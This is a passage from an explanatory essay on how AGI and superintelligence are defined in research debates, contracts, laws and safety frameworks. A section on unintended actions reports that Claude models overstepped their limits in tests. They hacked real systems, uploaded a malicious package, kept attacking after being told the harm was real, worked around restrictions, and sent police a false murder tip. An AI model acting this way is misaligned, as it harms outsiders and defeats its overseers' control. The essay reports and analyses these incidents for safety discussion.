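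Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but he gave a good account of what could go wrong. He began with a comment by Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and later find an error in the proof or in the formal notion of security it used. Karnofsky added that the programmers' values might themselves be catastrophic, or that the machine might have a mistaken picture of the world that came to light only after it had changed a great deal. He wrote that complex plans usually fail "when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

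Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky couldn't know in advance that so many careful people would miss something, and that what humans want is complicated, but only finitely so. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's 90% figure, but it doesn't make any of the errors on his list less likely.

Karnofsky proposed building "tools" instead of "agents". His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent would also work out the best route, but would then drive there. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, because it has no goal beyond displaying its results. He thought AGI would probably be a tool, as nearly all software could be, and that a general tool might help people work out how to make agents safe.

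This proposal restricts what a system can do and leaves the user to decide whether to act on its output. Yudkowsky argued that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a tool identifies a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can check in their head how the protein will fold, so the user must either trust the answer or do without it. Similarly, a justification of one of Deep Blue's chess moves would consist of billions of sequences of moves. Designers could require the tool to give only plans that people understand, but then they would have to specify what it means for a person to understand something. A tool that selects explanations by their effect on the user also begins to steer the user. One commenter imagined a prognosis that came true because the patient believed it.

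He also pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and a trading program that waited for approval would miss its trades. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists further problems with systems that only answer questions, including that people can misuse even a safe one. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 discussion, quotes Gwern's economic argument that AIs limited to computation will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than ones that act for themselves.

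Both sides turned out to be partly right. The first widely used general models worked much as Karnofsky had expected: they displayed text, and people decided what to do with it. Although such tools may well be safer, within a few years developers had connected the same kind of model to browsers, files and code, because customers preferred finished work to advice. OpenAI's coding agents now run for far longer each day than its researchers work.

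Karnofsky considered this possibility and thought that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness. This is a reasonable guess about reckless people, but it applies less well to a company that wants a safety theory and sells agents in the meantime because none exists.

### Guaranteed safe AI

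David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, renewed the demand for a specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, led by Dalrymple.

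A water tank shows how this could work. The tank holds 100 litres, and an AI controls a pump that adds at most 5 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A simple safeguard checks the level every minute and lets the pump run for the next minute only if the tank contains 95 litres or less. The level can then reach 100 litres at most while the pump runs, and it can't rise while the pump is off, so a tank that starts with no more than 100 litres will never overflow.

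This proof doesn't mention the AI, so it applies whether the controller is a timer or a superintelligence, as long as the controller can't tamper with the safeguard. Nobody would need to define the controller's intelligence or know its aims, which is why the programme appeals to people who can't work out what happens inside a language model.

The proof also depends on its assumptions. If rain can get into the tank, the tank may overflow even though every step of the proof is correct. If the pump empties a neighbour's well, it still satisfies the specification, because nobody thought to include the well. Wei Dai and Karnofsky described these failures in 2012, and a proof checker can't detect either.

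Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of bodies, societies or the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most. For example, proving that no protein an AI designs will poison anyone would require a model of human biology that predicts the effect of every protein. A defender can answer that partial guarantees are still valuable, and that a cautious model can allow for several possible worlds at once. If the tank's model allows for up to 2 litres of rain a minute, the safeguard can stop the pump at 93 litres and add a drain for the rain that falls after that. This margin works like the one in Yudkowsky's bridge, but only if someone has thought to include rain in the model.

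The programme is therefore most convincing for systems with a defined scope, which brings it closer to Gebru and Torres's position. A world model is manageable for a power grid, a chip or a water tank, but not for an assistant that may talk to anybody about anything.

### Machine-checked proofs of software

Ordinary software is the best case for proof, because the world model can be an exact description of a chip. A proof covers every possible input, while a test checks only one at a time, and a 100-byte message can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms. The difficulty was always the labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) notes that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

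Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because writing proofs suits language models unusually well. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so they can rely on a proof it accepts without trusting the system that wrote it.

He was right about the labour. In the project that Anthropic describes carrying out with a partner called Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. It sometimes found bugs that it had to fix before a proof could succeed. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

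This is strong evidence for the verifier, one component of the guaranteed safe AI programme. An AI that nobody has proved safe can produce guarantees that people can rely on, for a large number of programs. It also helps that a memory error means much the same thing in every program, so nobody had to define good behaviour from scratch for each library.

That convenience is limited. A program can be free of memory errors and still send a payment to the wrong person. The result for RISC-V chips doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads. Most importantly, the proofs are about the libraries, not Claude. Nobody has an equally precise property that a general assistant should satisfy in every conversation, and Kleppmann himself expected the hard part to shift from writing proofs to knowing whether they prove what people care about.

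### Unintended actions by Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have, as is normal in capability tests.

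The testers knew that the models could hack and had told them to try. They considered this safe because they believed the scope of the tests was limited to the simulation. That belief was false, and very little else prevented the models from affecting systems outside the simulation. A mathematical proof of safety would have failed for the same reason if its world model had represented the test environment as sealed.

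The badly connected computer does not seem to fully explain what happened. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. A machine with the aim that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, of avoiding harmful consequences, should have stopped. Anthropic called the actions misaligned, but noted that the models were only trying to solve the exercises, never hid what they had done and in some cases tried to stop the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

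Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a wider set of cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

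These cases support Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that designers can't foresee everything a general system will do, since Anthropic presumably had no rule against inventing murder tips. They are much weaker evidence that such systems have dangerous goals of their own, because Claude seems mostly to have been finishing a task with too little regard for anything else. They also don't show that an exact definition of general intelligence would have helped, since measuring Claude's universal intelligence precisely would not have disconnected the test environment.

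They also bear on Goertzel's plan to learn from experiments. Anthropic learned from its tests by searching an enormous number of records, and it published what it found, but the tests had already harmed outsiders. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio had written in *Science* that governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that people can't safely test. These models don't quite fit that description, since a properly sealed environment would have contained their attacks. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which restricts where the models can act while its researchers work on the models' goals.

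## Definitions in company charters, contracts and laws

Researchers can leave a definition of general intelligence vague and revise it later. But once a company ties money to the definition, or a legislature ties a prison sentence to it, someone has to decide whether a particular system meets it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition compares machines with people at their jobs. It also affects when OpenAI must keep a promise in the charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, so OpenAI might have to judge that a rival is close to AGI before any system meets the definition.

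The word "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay. In an economy of 60 carers who earn £20,000 each and 40 engineers who earn £60,000 each, a system that outperforms only the engineers covers 40% of the jobs but two-thirds of the pay. It is therefore an AGI if "most" refers to pay, but not if it refers to jobs. The market value of work also changes. Once a machine translates for almost nothing, translation is worth much less, so a system could keep reducing the value of the work it does best.

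OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* words the definition differently, as "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out work and autonomy. A system that only answered questions might meet this definition but not the charter's. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they deal more with the present and less with a future AGI. In *Our principles*, OpenAI still expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers on safety problems before going further.

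### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. The definition in OpenAI's charter was far too vague to settle such a dispute.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before: OpenAI would have AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to. This is a poor definition of intelligence, because a narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertisements could qualify, while a general system might earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away. It makes more sense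 as a contract term, because it kept Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology in force until the investors could expect their money. But the companies could still disagree about whether a system was "capable of generating" that much profit, since the answer depends on a forecast.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. The verdict mattered less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. But confirmation would still end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

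The companies changed the terms again six months later. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the agreement no longer has an AGI clause.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
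| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Nobody has to |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Only for technology short of AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Only for technology short of AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

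Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived, but this did not change the licence or the payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, because those terms now depend on calendar dates. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had previously tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel to determine whether AGI had been reached.

### "Significant generality" in the EU's AI Act

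The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not define AGI. These are models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition clearly covers ChatGPT's models and not chess programs, but the word "significant" is little help in classifying systems in between.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore add a numerical threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with two billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold.

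The compute threshold is only a sign of generality. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model took 10²⁴ operations to train but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks. This seems a sensible arrangement for a regulator, because officials can use the threshold to settle most cases with little effort and use their judgement on the rest.

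The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as testing for serious dangers. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

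### Two uses of "superintelligence" in Washington

President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which includes systems as simple as spam filters. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order leaves the legal definition unchanged. The new name does not subject these systems to any new rules.

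In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would make superintelligence a crime. They meant something closer to Bostrom's superintelligence, but their definition sets a lower bar than his. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

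That edit changes which systems are banned. A system that matches a typical adult on eight tasks out of ten but beats one on only four would probably be illegal under the first wording and legal under the second. The four academics who argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence would presumably have to say that the first wording banned those models. The result also depends on who the system is compared with, since one that beats typical adults at almost everything may still lose to the best specialist in each field.

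The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This avoids the argument about how broad a system's abilities must be. But nobody can test for this ability directly, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The summary of 3 September also counted "undermining the U.S. government" as disempowering humanity, and a good disinformation program might arguably be able to do that.

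### The precursor traits

The bill bans superintelligence and also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six of these characteristics, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that the others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

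Some of these traits are much more common than superintelligence. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a computer virus that rewrites its own code, Yampolskiy's example, modifies itself without becoming more intelligent. A defendant could argue that neither trait "could lead to" superintelligence in such a program, but a court would then need a theory of what does lead to it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

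Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason thinks that people could debate whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier to dispute.

The opposite argument may be stronger. "Automate the process" could mean automating all of it, which nobody has done. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's contribution. A jury would probably consider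 doubling the pace of a whole company's progress a great acceleration.

The sponsors might not regard this as a drafting error, since they want to pause advanced AI anyway. But the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and companies could then apply for a charter to build advanced systems. If nearly every such system has a banned trait, the department would have very little to license. It could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but removing a model's ability to help with AI research would probably also remove much of what makes it good at programming.

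Vagueness is also more serious in criminal law. The penalties are up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would have to predict before training which abilities a model will have, and developers of language models are rather bad at predicting this.

Even some people who want strict rules rejected the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes a bill by British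 lawmakers to ban superintelligence.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI, defines it as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Unlike the wide definition, this one would not ban systems that people already use. But it would be easy to evade and might ban almost nothing, because a company could keep one employee to approve each step and say that its research was not fully automated.

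Two other American drafts avoid some of these problems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill's definition of superintelligence, as given in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, requires a system to operate autonomously for long periods, have human-level cognition across most domains, and have the potential to modify itself to escape human control. This excludes the poker program and the virus, which lack the full set of traits. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a proposal in the House of Representatives, defines terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", which focus it on the newest models and the damage they might do.

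### Computing power as a substitute for ability

Most of these laws and bills rely somewhere on a count of training operations:

| Law or bill | Operations used in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10²³, plus the ability to generate certain content | A sign that the model is general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ or more | Development pauses |
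| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Counts as a frontier model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ | Counts as advanced AI |

Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Two people who calculate it honestly will also get the same answer. But it has the same fault that Yudkowsky found in measuring intelligence by memory and processing power, since it measures the resources that go into a system rather than what the system can do.

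Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could not have been sure whether a model exceeded the limit.

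A fixed threshold for training compute becomes a worse measure of capability as methods improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms and architectures that get more from each operation. If new methods are five times as efficient as old ones, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations can match an older one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, set with the older model in mind, would cover that model but not the equally capable newer one.

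Abilities can also change after training, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 when different software let it keep its earlier reasoning.

Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ operations helps for a while. Kaplan's figure does not show how many Claude models fall below that limit, which may still cover the best ones. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The same limit therefore covers both a model that Hendrycks and colleagues scored at 27% of the way to AGI and models that can help prove theorems. A count of operations works best as an initial test that officials can overrule, which is how the EU's guidelines use it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill offers a slower remedy. Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

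### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly don't use the term AGI. They list dangerous abilities and set the level of each at which the company must add safeguards. Under the framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

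Testers could investigate this directly by giving a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only the internet. A difference in success rates, such as 5% versus 30%, would indicate how much the model affects novices' performance, without requiring the testers to judge its intelligence.

The threshold for AI research is harder to apply. The version of Anthropic's framework effective from July 2026 sets one at "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automating that research is a plausible cause.

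This account includes neither a length of time for "sustained" progress nor a date when AI began to contribute "much". METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping a lot by the end of that period, the true baseline is slower than the progress measured then, and the speed-up is larger. If Anthropic once made faster progress for a few months without AI's help, and those months count as sustained, the speed-up is smaller.

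METR's range is also wide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with a central estimate of 2, so the evidence is compatible with Anthropic being well short of the threshold or well past it. Anthropic said in its stock market listing document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because METR's report is redacted in places.

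The choice of what to measure makes an even bigger difference. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' output, because new ideas are only one source of progress and researchers also need computing power to test them. She roughly estimates that researchers would have to discover better methods two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour, or perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. But if AI did 26% of the work and people kept working at their old speed, total output would rise by only about 35%. A company could therefore describe the same laboratory as 1.35, 2 or 12 times as fast, depending on what it counted.

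Supporters of these thresholds can argue that they make a definition of general intelligence unnecessary. A government worried about new diseases needs to know whether a model helps people make them, and it could not learn this from Hendrycks and colleagues' ten scores. A narrow model for designing proteins might be more dangerous in this respect than a general assistant. Separate thresholds also let people match the safeguard to the danger, for example by screening questions about viruses or securing a model's parameters against theft.

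A list of dangerous abilities can include only those that somebody has already thought of. Airlines had long lists of forbidden luggage before 2015, but added hoverboards only after their batteries began to catch fire. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked abilities in April 2025 and handled it through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, so two companies with similar models disagreed about whether to list one of the more obvious candidates. A model can also cause harm without any dangerous ability, as when a Claude model showed poor judgement and sent the police in Philadelphia a false murder tip through a web form.

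Abilities can also combine. A model might be slightly below the threshold for hacking and only fairly good at impersonating people and planning ahead. If it can use all three abilities in one operation, it may achieve something a specialist hacker could not, like Yudkowsky's engineer with the honeycomb dam. Testing each ability separately would probably not reveal this.

The threshold for AI research partly makes up for an incomplete list. A system that greatly speeds up research will bring other abilities sooner, including ones nobody has listed, so reaching the threshold is a reasonable warning of them. But to apply the threshold, Anthropic has to measure "overall capabilities", and METR's published estimate uses an internal version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. That number depends on which benchmarks are included and how much each one counts. If most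 of them test programming and mathematics, a year of rapid progress in those two subjects will look like progress in all abilities.

A list of dangerous abilities is still a better trigger for safeguards than any definition of AGI so far, because people can test and debate each item separately. A measure of breadth would help developers decide when to look for dangerous abilities that nobody has listed. If a new model suddenly improved on many unrelated tasks, its developer would have good reason to look for them, even if the model was still some way from every existing threshold.
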